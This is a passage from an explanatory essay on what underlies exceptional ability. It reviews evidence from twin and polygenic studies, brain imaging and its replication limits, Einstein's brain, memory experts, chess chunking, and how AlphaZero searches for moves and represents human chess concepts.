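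The advantage may also be smaller for the most demanding outcomes. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% for about four decades, and 4.1% of them earned tenure at a major research university. In two groups from the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5% and 4.3% earned tenure at research-intensive universities, less than twice the rate in the top 1%. The comparison is rough because the more selective groups had about ten years less to earn tenure and many may have preferred other careers.

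A strict threshold at an IQ of 120, or even at the top 1%, is therefore hard to defend for doctorates, patents and publications. Whether the same holds for discoveries of Nobel quality is much less certain, because such people are too rare for even a study of 5,000 to say much about them. (One SMPY participant did win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at 31.)

### What the scores leave unexplained

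The letter to *Science* was right that many other factors are involved. About 96% of the 1,650 people in the four-decade follow-up did not get tenure at a major research university. Even when the top and bottom quarters differ greatly, a person's quarter may predict their outcome very weakly. Suppose that 3%, 6%, 10% and 16% of the four quarters, from bottom to top, hold a patent. People in the top quarter are then more than five times as likely to have one as people in the bottom quarter, yet a person's quarter explains only about 3% of the variance in who has a patent. Variance explained tends to be low for rare yes-or-no outcomes, but even in the top quarter, 84% of people in this example have no patent.

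Spatial ability accounts for some of what is left. SMPY tested 563 of its participants on spatial tasks, such as imagining how an object looks after rotation. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Among these 160, SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variance in which of four kinds of achievement they had, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. People with patents tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, while those who published in the humanities and social sciences tended to be stronger verbally. These percentages cover only the type of achievement among the 160, so they do not show how well the tests predict who will patent or publish, or how important the work will be.

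### From twins to DNA

Twins make it easier to separate inheritance from upbringing than Galton's family records did. Identical twins have nearly the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar circumstances, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from their genes. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.85 on a test and fraternal twins at 0.60. The gap of 0.25 reflects half of the genetic effect, so doubling it gives 0.50. This is the heritability, the share of differences in a trait within one population that goes with genetic differences.

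*Genetics and intelligence differences* describes a study of 11,000 twin pairs in which high intelligence, defined as the top 15%, had a heritability of 0.50, compared with 0.55 for the rest of the range. A Swedish study used military test results from 3 million 18-year-old men, including 370,000 pairs of siblings and 9,000 pairs of twins. It also found that being in the top 4% was about as heritable as differences in the rest of the distribution, and ran in families just as much. So the same kinds of genetic influence probably affect very able people and everyone else, but very able people have more of them in their favour. Someone in the top 4% is still far from the level of a leading physicist, so these studies can't rule out unusual causes at the extreme.

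Twin studies estimate the total contribution of genes without identifying any. For that, researchers use genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants, one at a time, to see whether people who carry a variant score slightly higher or lower. Thousands of variants turn out to matter, and each has a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds them up:

score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + …

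where G is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and w is the variant's estimated effect.

Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, calculated polygenic g scores for 10,000 white British children. The scores explained almost none of the variance in cognitive ability in infancy, a modest share in childhood, and 12% by early adulthood. They explained 15% of the variance in a factor representing the part of cognitive ability that was stable across ages.

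Twelve per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. A person two SDs above average on the polygenic score, which is higher than about 98% of people, would have an expected IQ of about 110. The IQs of people with that score would still have an SD of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, so the score is close to useless for identifying a future Einstein at birth.

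Part of the gap between 12% and the twin estimates of around 50% probably comes from rare variants that these studies miss and from errors in estimating many tiny effects. Twin studies may also overstate heritability if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

Some of the 12% may not reflect a direct effect of the child's own genes either. Parents who pass on variants associated with education also tend to provide homes with more books and better schools nearby. Comparing siblings helps remove this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets. *Life without sex*, a genetic study of sexlessness, notes in passing that scores for traits related to social status predict differences between families better than differences within them. *Non-cognitive skills mediate education-related polygenic score associations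 with academic achievement across development* attributes part of the link between education-related scores and school results to skills other than cognitive ability, so these scores reflect more than reasoning.

### Emergenesis

A polygenic score assumes that the effects of variants add up. The psychologist David Lykken thought that some traits instead depend on a whole configuration of genes and disappear if any part is missing. He called this emergenesis.

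Suppose a trait appears only in people who have all eight of a set of specific genetic variants. A mother carries one copy of four of them and a father carries one copy of the other four, so neither has the trait. Each of their children has a one-half chance of inheriting each variant, and so a 1 in 256 chance of inheriting all eight. If one child has the trait, an identical twin will have it too, but a fraternal twin has only a 1 in 256 chance. The trait hardly runs in families, even though it is entirely genetic. If genius worked like this, it would explain why a great scientist can come from an undistinguished family and have unremarkable children.

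*Research with twins* (Lykken, 1982) reported that on some measures identical twins were very similar even when raised apart, while fraternal twins were no more alike than unrelated people. *Emergenesis* (Lykken, Bouchard and colleagues, 1992) suggested "more speculatively" that leadership and genius might also be emergenic.

The evidence is thin even for ordinary traits. In a later paper, Lykken identified at least two traits in the Minnesota study of twins reared apart for which identical twins correlated strongly and fraternal twins close to zero. But among twins raised together, fraternal pairs were about half as similar as identical pairs, as expected if genetic effects simply add up. Lykken attributed the fraternal twins' greater similarity to their shared upbringing. The near-zero correlations may also be partly due to chance, since separated fraternal twins are hard to find in large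 numbers.

No such data exist for genius, because nobody has a sample of Nobel laureates with twins. High general ability doesn't fit the idea well, because it ran in families in the Swedish study. A milder version of the idea doesn't need any unusual genetics. Suppose each of the eight multiplying factors in the earlier example is fully heritable, and a sibling of the most productive researcher has a three-quarters chance of matching on each one. The sibling would then match on all eight only about 10% of the time.

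### Why a list of variants is not a recipe

A geneticist can break down a person's high polygenic score into the exact contribution of each variant. But the score only covers variants that differ between people, so it leaves out those that everyone shares, even if no one could think without them.

The differences can also be small. If 1,000 variants had equal effects, and each had a helpful and an unhelpful version that were equally common, the average person would carry 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000, with an SD of about 22. Someone three SDs above average would carry about 1,067. Two people with that total may have quite different sets of helpful variants, so there is no particular combination to copy.

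A variant's weight in a score also doesn't describe what the variant does. The weight is an average association in a certain population under certain conditions, and it leaves out the brain growth and years of learning that come between the DNA and a solved problem. Someone could still use the scores to select embryos, much as Galton's breeders selected horses, and perhaps raise the average result slightly. Identical twins carry the same genome and usually reason about equally well, but this similarity doesn't explain how either of them reasons.

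## What brain studies of exceptional people show

Genetic variants affect how well people reason mainly by affecting their brains, so brain studies might supply some of the missing steps between DNA and reasoning. Cleverer people do tend to have bigger brains, which is the oldest idea in the field, but the relationship is weak. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that volume explains about 6% of the variance in IQ. Someone whose brain is two standard deviations larger than average has an expected IQ of only about 107.

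Early estimates were much higher. The first study to measure brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which takes pictures of a living brain, reported a correlation of 0.51. A 2005 analysis of the studies then available found 0.33. Pietschnig and colleagues combined the data in many reasonable ways, and every result fell between 0.10 and 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

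Brain volume also reveals little about how the brain works. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for the difference in size.

### Regions and effort

Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain imaging studies and proposed that intelligence depends on a network linking the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, with the frontal lobes. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* describes four stages of reasoning in their parieto-frontal integration theory. Regions at the back and sides of the brain process what the person sees or hears. The parietal cortex extracts the relevant information, the frontal cortex works out a solution,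 and the anterior cingulate, a region on the brain's inner surface, selects a response.

This account mostly describes where each step of reasoning happens. It leaves out the part that needs explaining, which is how the frontal cortex works out a solution.

There is good evidence that some of these regions matter. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, used the effects of brain damage to map a network for reasoning in the right frontal lobe. It is harder to show that the same regions make some people better at reasoning than others. In *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*, researchers scanned people while they solved pattern puzzles, divided the cortex into 200 regions, and tested whether any region had more connections to the rest in people with higher scores. The strongest correlations between connections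 and scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.31, mainly in frontal, parietal and movement-related areas, but none was significant after correction for the number of regions. Without that correction, about 10 regions in 200 would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Haier also started a second line of research, on how hard the brain works. He measured how much glucose people's brains consumed during a task and found that people with higher test scores consumed less. This became the neural efficiency hypothesis. *EEG theta and alpha oscillations during tactical decision-making* notes that many later studies supported it and some did not. Task difficulty seems to explain part of the disagreement. A review cited in *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence* found that able people's brains are less active than other people's on easy and moderate tasks, but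 may be more active on very hard ones.

Low brain activity may be a result of ability rather than an explanation of it. Someone who has memorized that 17 × 6 is 102 has less to do than someone who must work it out. The claim that more able people show less brain activity has the least support for problems that are very hard even for them, and leading researchers spend much of their time on such problems.

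### Larger and faster neurons

*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) is based on living human neurons, which researchers can rarely obtain. Surgeons treating epilepsy or tumours sometimes have to remove healthy tissue from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, to reach diseased tissue underneath. The team collected the healthy tissue from 46 patients who had taken an IQ test shortly before surgery, and kept slices of it alive in the laboratory.

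Researchers measured the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, in 72 neurons from 25 patients. Patients with longer dendrites tended to have higher IQs, with a correlation of 0.51. The researchers also made 129 neurons from 31 patients fire repeatedly. A neuron's electrical pulse rises more slowly when the neuron has just fired, and this slowing was greater in patients with lower IQs. At 20 to 40 pulses per second, the speed of the rise fell to 74% of its initial value in patients with IQs below 100, compared with 84% in those above 100.

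Computer models of the same neurons suggested how the two findings could be related. Long dendrites draw more current away from where the pulse begins, which makes the pulse start more abruptly and lets the neuron time its pulses to match faster changes in its input. In the models, the largest neurons could follow 400 to 500 changes a second and the smallest only about 200.

Later work connects these cells to the genetic studies. *Genes associated with cognitive ability and HAR show overlapping expression patterns* reports that neurons in which genes linked to cognitive ability were more active had longer dendrites and faster pulses. We therefore have a rough account of how genes lead to larger neurons, and larger neurons to better timing. Nobody has shown how better timing helps a person solve a particular problem, and the patients were not exceptional. Only 12 of the 46 had an IQ above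 100, and the highest was 125.

### Why small studies find large effects

A correlation of 0.51 from 25 people is also very imprecise, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.75. The first MRI study of brain volume reported 0.51 too, but studies with much larger samples have since found a correlation half that size.

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) showed how common this problem is. It used three datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to correlate test scores or mental health with features of the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex at one point or how closely two regions' activity rises and falls together. In the main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample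 was 0.16. A typical brain imaging study has about 25 participants, and at that size the 99% margin of error for a correlation is ±0.52.

Suppose the true correlation between some brain feature and reasoning is 0.1. With 25 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size can only detect the relationship if it overestimates its strength at least fourfold. Most such studies will find nothing significant and may never be published, while the few that find a significant correlation get published. When someone repeats one of those, the correlation usually shrinks and is no longer significant. Marek and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of significant findings would replicate at sample sizes below 500, and 25% with nearly 2,000 people.

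Other researchers have disputed parts of this. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that studies can use fewer people if they combine many brain features into one prediction. Marek and colleagues themselves got a correlation of 0.39 that way when they predicted scores on a test of acquired knowledge from connections across the brain. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, question the method behind estimates of replicability, so the exact percentages may change. Even if both criticisms are right, a correlation between one brain feature and one test score is still not believable when it comes from 25 people.

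The problem is worse for exceptional people because there are so few of them. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes an experiment that compared eight mathematically gifted adolescents with eight others. With groups that small, a difference in a brain measure has to exceed about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. A study of living Nobel laureates could not reach 2,000 participants, because only about a thousand people have ever won the prize and most of them have died.

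### Einstein's brain

Studies of Einstein's brain have a sample of one. After Einstein died in 1955, the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain without the family's permission and had parts of it cut into 240 blocks. Scientific American's *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain* counts half a dozen reports on it by 2015, each proposing a different feature as the possible source of his genius. Marian Diamond found a high proportion of glial cells, which support neurons, and Britt Anderson found densely packed cells in the prefrontal cortex. According to Bownds's *Features of Einstein's brain* (2009), Sandra Witelson's team reported that his parietal lobes were 15% wider than normal. Dean Falk noticed a knob in the area that controls the left hand, a feature that earlier work had linked to musical talent. The whole brain weighed 1,230 grams, at the low end of average.

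The psychologist Terence Hines reviewed these studies in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (2014) and concluded that they do not show that the structure of Einstein's brain reflects his abilities. Diamond's paper examined seven measures in four areas of the brain, and one of the 28 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, according to an analysis by Hines that the blogger Neuroskeptic quotes in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?* (2014). If Einstein's brain had been ordinary, we would expect 1.4 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 76%.

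Hines also objects that researchers look for an unusual feature first and explain it afterwards. Einstein described the elements of his thinking as partly muscular, and Falk's team found this interesting because the brain areas controlling his face and tongue were enlarged. Hines doubts that anyone would have predicted enlarged face and tongue areas from Einstein's description. He proposes testing whether experts can pick out Einstein's brain tissue from unlabeled microscope slides.

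Even if the experts succeeded, this would only show that Einstein's brain was unusual, and every brain is unusual in some respect. If researchers measure 100 unrelated features of a bus driver's brain, about five of them will be among the most extreme 5% of people. In the nineteenth century, the anatomist Rudolf Wagner found that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss and a washerwoman both had intricately folded brains.

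A real difference could also be a result of Einstein's work. Diamond thought heavy use of the tissue had produced the extra glial cells, although journalists reported them as the cause of his genius. Harvey removed the brain 40 years after Einstein completed general relativity, so nobody can know what it looked like before he did that work.

### Professional mathematicians

Marek and colleagues do not extend their criticism to small studies that compare each person with themselves, for example during two different tasks. Researchers can learn a lot from a few people this way, because the effects are often much larger and stable differences between people cancel out.

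*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. While a scanner tracked changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, participants listened to short statements about advanced mathematics or about nature and history. They had four seconds to think before judging each statement true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements right and 65% of the others. The controls did about as well on the general statements (64%) but got only 37% of the mathematical ones right, where guessing would give 33%.

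When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in parietal, frontal and lower temporal regions on both sides of the brain. Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated the same network, which hardly overlapped with the areas for language and general knowledge. Difficulty does not seem to explain this, since easy mathematical statements activated the network more than hard general ones. (Einstein said that words did not seem to play any part in his thinking, which fits.)

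Numbers and formulas activated the same sites in the controls, so the network is not special to mathematicians. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) found a similar network in blind mathematicians, so it does not depend on sight. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* (Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues, 2026) followed children from preschool into the first years of school and found that the network was already there before they started school. Schooling refined it rather than simply recruiting new areas.

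These are some of the best findings about where exceptional thinking happens, but they don't explain what makes one mathematician better than another. The experiment compared people who understood the statements with people who mostly did not. It did not compare Fields medallists with ordinary professors. Activity in a region also doesn't show what the region computes.

People may also reach the same answer in different ways. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes an experiment in which two people who could name the weekday of dates centuries away showed considerably different patterns of brain activity. In *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, Minati and Sigala (2013) found that even one such expert used different methods, relying mostly on visual and memory areas of the brain for familiar dates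 and on frontal areas for remote ones. In cases like these, a feat may have no single mechanism to reproduce.

### Before and after learning London

If experts' brains differ from other people's, training may have changed them, or people with suitable brains may have been more likely to become experts. To tell these apart, researchers have to scan people before they start training. Earlier studies had found that licensed London taxi drivers have more grey matter than other people in the back part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned trainee drivers before they began memorising about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest. Learning these usually takes three to four years, and about half of trainees never qualify.

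Woollett and Maguire scanned 79 trainee London taxi drivers and 31 men who were not training, then scanned most of them again three to four years later. At the first scan, the researchers found no detectable differences in IQ, memory or brain structure between the trainees who later qualified, those who later failed and the men who were not training. By the second scan, grey matter in the back of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 returning trainees who had qualified. The researchers detected no growth in the 20 returning trainees who had failed or in the men who had not trained.

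This is strong evidence that learning changed the brain, but it doesn't fully rule out selection. With groups of 39 and 20, the first scan could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Those who qualified had also trained for about twice as many hours a week as those who failed. Woollett and Maguire point out that the trainees who qualified may have been genetically predisposed to brain changes from training, which a scan beforehand would not reveal.

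The growth does not fully explain the trainees' skill either. Those who failed also became better than the untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks, without any detectable growth. Those who qualified became worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, so gaining the new skill may have weakened this kind of memory. Woollett and Maguire could not tell from the scans whether the extra volume came from new neurons, new connections, longer dendrites or glial cells, or how any of these stores a route.

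London has produced thousands of these taxi drivers, so the skill is reproducible, and the change in the brain seems to come with it. But drivers acquire the skill through years of studying streets and sitting exams, a method developed without brain scans. Some researchers have tried to raise intelligence by stimulating the brain, for instance with weak alternating currents. Even if stimulation made people reason faster, it would not teach them 25,000 streets, or the mathematics that Amalric and Dehaene's controls had never learned.

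## Pattern recognition in memory experts, chess masters and chess programs

The most complete account of how stored knowledge produces exceptional performance concerns Steve Faloon, the student who learned to repeat about 80 random digits. Chase and Ericsson read him one digit per second and asked him after each attempt what he had been thinking. For the first four days, like nearly everyone, he repeated the digits to himself and perhaps set aside a group or two at the start. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that on the fourth day he explained at length that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped past 10, and he mentioned for the first time that he was thinking of the digits as running times.

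### How Faloon recalled 80 digits

Before each attempt, Faloon decided how to divide the digits into groups of three and four. He held each group in mind as sounds until it was complete, then searched his knowledge of running for a match. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. The next group was already arriving while he did this, so he worked about four to seven seconds behind the voice reading the digits. After three months he could list 210 kinds of running time, including 81 for the mile alone. Some groups can't be a time, so he added other codes for these, and 896 became "eighty-nine point six years old, very old man."

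This code still left him with about 22 groups, far more than anyone can keep in order in short-term memory. He kept track of them with a memorised, ordered set of positions, which Chase and Ericsson (1982) call a retrieval structure in *Skill and Working Memory*. Faloon put each coded group in a position, combined a few positions into a larger group, and later combined the larger groups as well. To recall the digits, he went through the positions in order and decoded each group, turning "near-record mile" back into 3492, for example.

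A third person's failure shows how much the retrieval structure matters. She coded digits as dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m., and at first she improved about as fast as Faloon. But she tried to hold all the codes in short-term memory. She got stuck at about 18 digits, or four coded groups, and quit after about 100 hours. She might have invented a retrieval structure if she had continued, but she stopped improving at about the point the theory predicts for someone without one.

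People can be wrong about how they think, so Chase and Ericsson also tested Faloon's reports. They wrote a computer program that used his coding rules, and about 90% of the time it correctly predicted how he would code a string of digits. His span fell by about 20% when they gave him digits he couldn't code as running times, and rose from 15.3 to 19.5 digits when every group could be a running time. When he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling the digits, he lost only the last group, so the rest can't have depended on silent repetition. They also read him one group from a list and asked which group came before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds to answer when both groups were in the same larger group and 10.1 seconds when they weren't.

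Practice with digits did not improve Faloon's memory in general. After three months, he could still repeat only about six consonants. His coded groups never grew beyond five digits, which suggests that his short-term memory stayed the same size and that he learned to rely on it less.

Chase and Ericsson then trained a second runner, Dario Donatelli, to use Faloon's system. He reached 68 digits after 286 sessions and 104 after around 800 hours of practice. When researchers tested him again about 30 years later, he managed only 10 digits on the first day, but 19 after three more days. Codes unrelated to running can also work. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two students turned digits into historical dates or concrete nouns, although the one who reached 90 digits received only digits that suited that student's knowledge of history.

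Faloon and Donatelli had essentially finished building their codes and retrieval structures after 100 hours of practice, yet both kept improving through 250. Chase and Ericsson think the two men became faster at coding and retrieving, but this part of the explanation is weaker because neither man could describe the change and the researchers had little data on it.

The program also doesn't explain how Faloon invented the code, because Chase and Ericsson gave it the rules after he had discovered them. It doesn't explain how he handled digits that didn't fit the code, either. He started turning 564 into a mile in 6:04, with a mental note that he had converted it, and he regrouped 13 digits so that more of them would form running times. This gap hardly matters for teaching digit recall, since Donatelli could learn the system from someone else, but it matters more for research, where the achievement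 is often finding a new method.

### Training novices to match memory athletes

In *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory* (2017), Dresler, Shirer and colleagues studied 23 of the world's most successful memory athletes, then trained ordinary people in the method of loci, one of the athletes' main techniques. A person using this method imagines each item at a landmark along a familiar route. To remember "candle, horse, bread", someone might picture a candle burning on their doorstep, a horse blocking the front gate and a loaf stuck in the postbox. Retracing the route mentally brings back the words in order. The route works like Faloon's retrieval structure.

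Goldman reports in *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* that 17 memory athletes recalled an average of nearly 71 words from a list of 72 after 20 minutes, while people without training recalled about 40. The researchers then divided 51 novices into three groups. One practised the method of loci every day for six weeks, another practised working memory tasks for the same period, and the third had no training. The loci group ended up recalling almost as many words as the athletes, and did about as well on a new list four months later. The other two groups did not make such gains.

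Because the working memory group also practised for six weeks, the comparison suggests that the technique made the difference, rather than effort or familiarity with tests. People may not all use the technique in the same way, though. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* notes that expert memorizers may sometimes rely less on moving through an imagined place and more on words or sequences.

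Dresler and colleagues also scanned the novices at rest before and after training. In the loci group, the pattern of connections between brain regions became more like the athletes', and people whose pattern changed more in this way tended to improve more. This correlation comes from a small sample and is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison.

The athletes scored close to the maximum, so the 72-word test could not measure how much better they were than the trainees. The study therefore doesn't show that six weeks of training can produce a world champion. Faloon's 80 digits no longer look extraordinary. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world class memorist* describes Feng Wang, who recalled 300 digits heard at one per second to win the World Memory Championship, and 200 in the laboratory.

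The best memory athletes may differ from other people in brain structure as well as technique. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* reports that 23 leading memory athletes had larger hippocampi than matched controls, and that the volume of one part of the hippocampus predicted their world ranking. Years of training could have caused this, as with London's taxi drivers, but nobody scanned the athletes before they took up the sport, so the cause is uncertain.

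### What chess masters remember

In experiments that began in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced nearly all the pieces correctly, while novices managed three or four. When William Chase and Herbert Simon placed the pieces at random in 1973, masters did about as badly as everyone else, which suggests that their advantage with real positions did not come from better visual memory in general.

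Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, familiar patterns that a person stores in memory and recognises as one unit. A master sees a castled king, the rook beside it and the three pawns in front as one chunk, while a novice sees five separate pieces. A master who can hold seven chunks averaging four pieces each would remember 28 pieces. A random board contains few familiar patterns, so the master has to remember pieces one at a time, like a novice.

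Chase and Ericsson describe similar findings in bridge, architecture, electronics and computer programming. The most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 when the lines were scrambled. They also describe an experiment by Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev with go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones. In go, players try to surround the opponent's stones, while in gomoku they try to get five of their own in a row. Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people both games and showed them the same arrangement twice, rotated and with the colours swapped the second time so that nobody noticed. People who thought they were looking at a go position recalled the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it was gomoku, the advantage reversed. A chunk therefore depends on what a person is trying to do as well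 as on what they see.

One problem with the original theory was that masters often remembered more chunks than short-term memory should hold. Neil Charness also found that doing other tasks between seeing the board and rebuilding it did little harm to recall. Both results resemble what Chase and Ericsson later found with Faloon, and they suggest that masters quickly store positions in long-term memory too.

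In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon proposed that masters do this with templates. A template is a large familiar pattern with slots for the details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the places of a dozen pieces and leave slots for where the bishops went and which pawn has advanced. Filling the slots takes much less time than memorising the whole position. Gobet and Simon showed players up to five boards for five seconds each, and the strongest players remembered more than should have been possible under the chunk theory. With practice, one master learned to recall up to nine boards, with as many as 160 pieces in the right places.

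Gobet and Simon built this theory into a program called CHREST. It descends from EPAM, an older model that learns by growing a tree of tests to tell patterns apart. Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995) used a version of EPAM to simulate an expert at digit recall, so closely related programs have simulated both digit recall and memory for chess positions. CHREST learns by moving a simulated eye over positions from masters' games. When it can't distinguish a new pattern from a stored one, it adds a test to the tree. After this training, it scans a new position for a limited time and rebuilds the board from the chunks and templates it recognised.

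Versions of CHREST with more chunks recall more pieces, just as stronger players do. The program also reproduced people's recall fairly closely when Gobet and Simon varied the viewing time from 1 to 60 seconds. It predicts that masters do slightly better than weaker players even on random boards, because a few of the many patterns they know will appear there by chance. Gobet and Simon found this small advantage in people as well, so Chase and Simon's original result was not quite right.

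Here CHREST reproduces memory for positions, which is only part of chess. It can rebuild a master's board without being able to choose the next move. Chase and Simon thought that chunks help players mainly because each one brings suitable moves to mind, but recall experiments don't test this directly. Good recall could be largely a by-product of years spent studying positions.

De Groot's other work gives some support to the idea that recognition guides play. When players thought aloud about a position, grandmasters did not look much further ahead than weaker players, but they considered better moves. Recognition seems to spare the player from trying most of the possibilities, as the clicking dials do on Simon's safe. Later studies found that stronger players do look somewhat further ahead, so an explanation of chess skill must also include search.

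### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines recognition and search and plays far better than any person. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its main part is a neural network, a program containing millions of numbers that training adjusts. The network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each legal move, high for moves that look promising, and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

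The program then explores how the game might continue. At each position it follows the move a with the highest score under this rule:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave that move before the search tried it. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c controls how much the search explores. A move therefore scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

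Suppose c is 1, the search has made 16 trials, and there are only three possible moves.

| Move | First impression, P | Trials, N(a) | Average value, Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knight | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Rook | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pawn | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The bonus for the rook move is 0.3 × 4 / 6, or 0.20. The rook move has the highest score, so AlphaZero follows it, chooses a reply for the opponent by the same rule, and continues until it reaches a position it has not examined before. Suppose the network finds a strong reply for the opponent and values the position at −0.40. The rook move's average over six trials drops to 0.10 and its score to 0.28, so AlphaZero returns to the knight move. It repeats this process hundreds or thousands of times, and in serious games it then plays the move it has tried most often.

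The search also trains the network. After a game of self-play, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to how often the search tried each move, and its values closer to the result of the game. In similar positions, the network can then produce immediately some of what previously took hundreds of trials to find, which improves later searches.

People seem to learn in a partly similar way. In a 1958 study that Chase and Ericsson describe, people learned gomoku over five weeks. At first they worked through sequences of moves, but they gradually began to look for patterns from which they already knew how to win. One such pattern had only four stones and looked harmless, but led to a win in 11 moves.

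DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so it relied much more on recognising which positions were worth examining. In this respect it was closer to a human player than Stockfish was.

But a person probably considers no more than about 100 positions before choosing a move, and AlphaZero examines that many in under two thousandths of a second. It also trained on about 44 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day 12,000 years to play.

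Recognition can replace much of this search once a program has learned enough. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of positions. Without any search during play, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. But Stockfish had searched extensively to produce those evaluations, so the network still depended on earlier search.

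### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and AlphaZero's concepts in humans

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so its concepts could have been completely different from people's. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this by looking inside the network for concepts that human players use. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

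The method is called probing. To test a network for a concept such as king safety, a researcher scores thousands of positions for it and records the activity inside the network as it processes each one. If a simple formula can predict the scores of new positions from that activity, the network contains information about king safety in an accessible form. McGrath and colleagues found a broad range of human concepts this way, and traced when in training and where in the network each appeared.

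Some of what masters notice seems to come from the structure of chess, since AlphaZero came to represent it without a human teacher. But a concept can be present in the network without affecting its moves, so probing alone doesn't show that AlphaZero and a grandmaster choose a move for the same reasons. They also go through different steps to choose a move, even if they share many concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people may not. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched the network for patterns of activity that distinguished the two. To check that a pattern was useful, they tested whether a weaker network could learn it from examples. They also discarded patterns that seemed common in human play.

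Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions of the same kinds. The study was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to unusual puzzles. Still, the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to break talent into parts that can be taught. Researchers extracted a component of a superhuman player's skill and passed some of it on to people without first putting it into words. The grandmasters learned it from examples, which is also how people pass on much of their tacit knowledge, meaning skill they can use but can't fully describe. But the grandmasters already knew an enormous amount about chess, and a beginner would probably learn nothing from the same positions.

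### Predicting players instead of beating them

A chess program can play much better than people without playing like them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how often strong chess programs chose the move that a human player had made. Neither Stockfish nor Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, matched more than 46% of the moves at any skill level tested.

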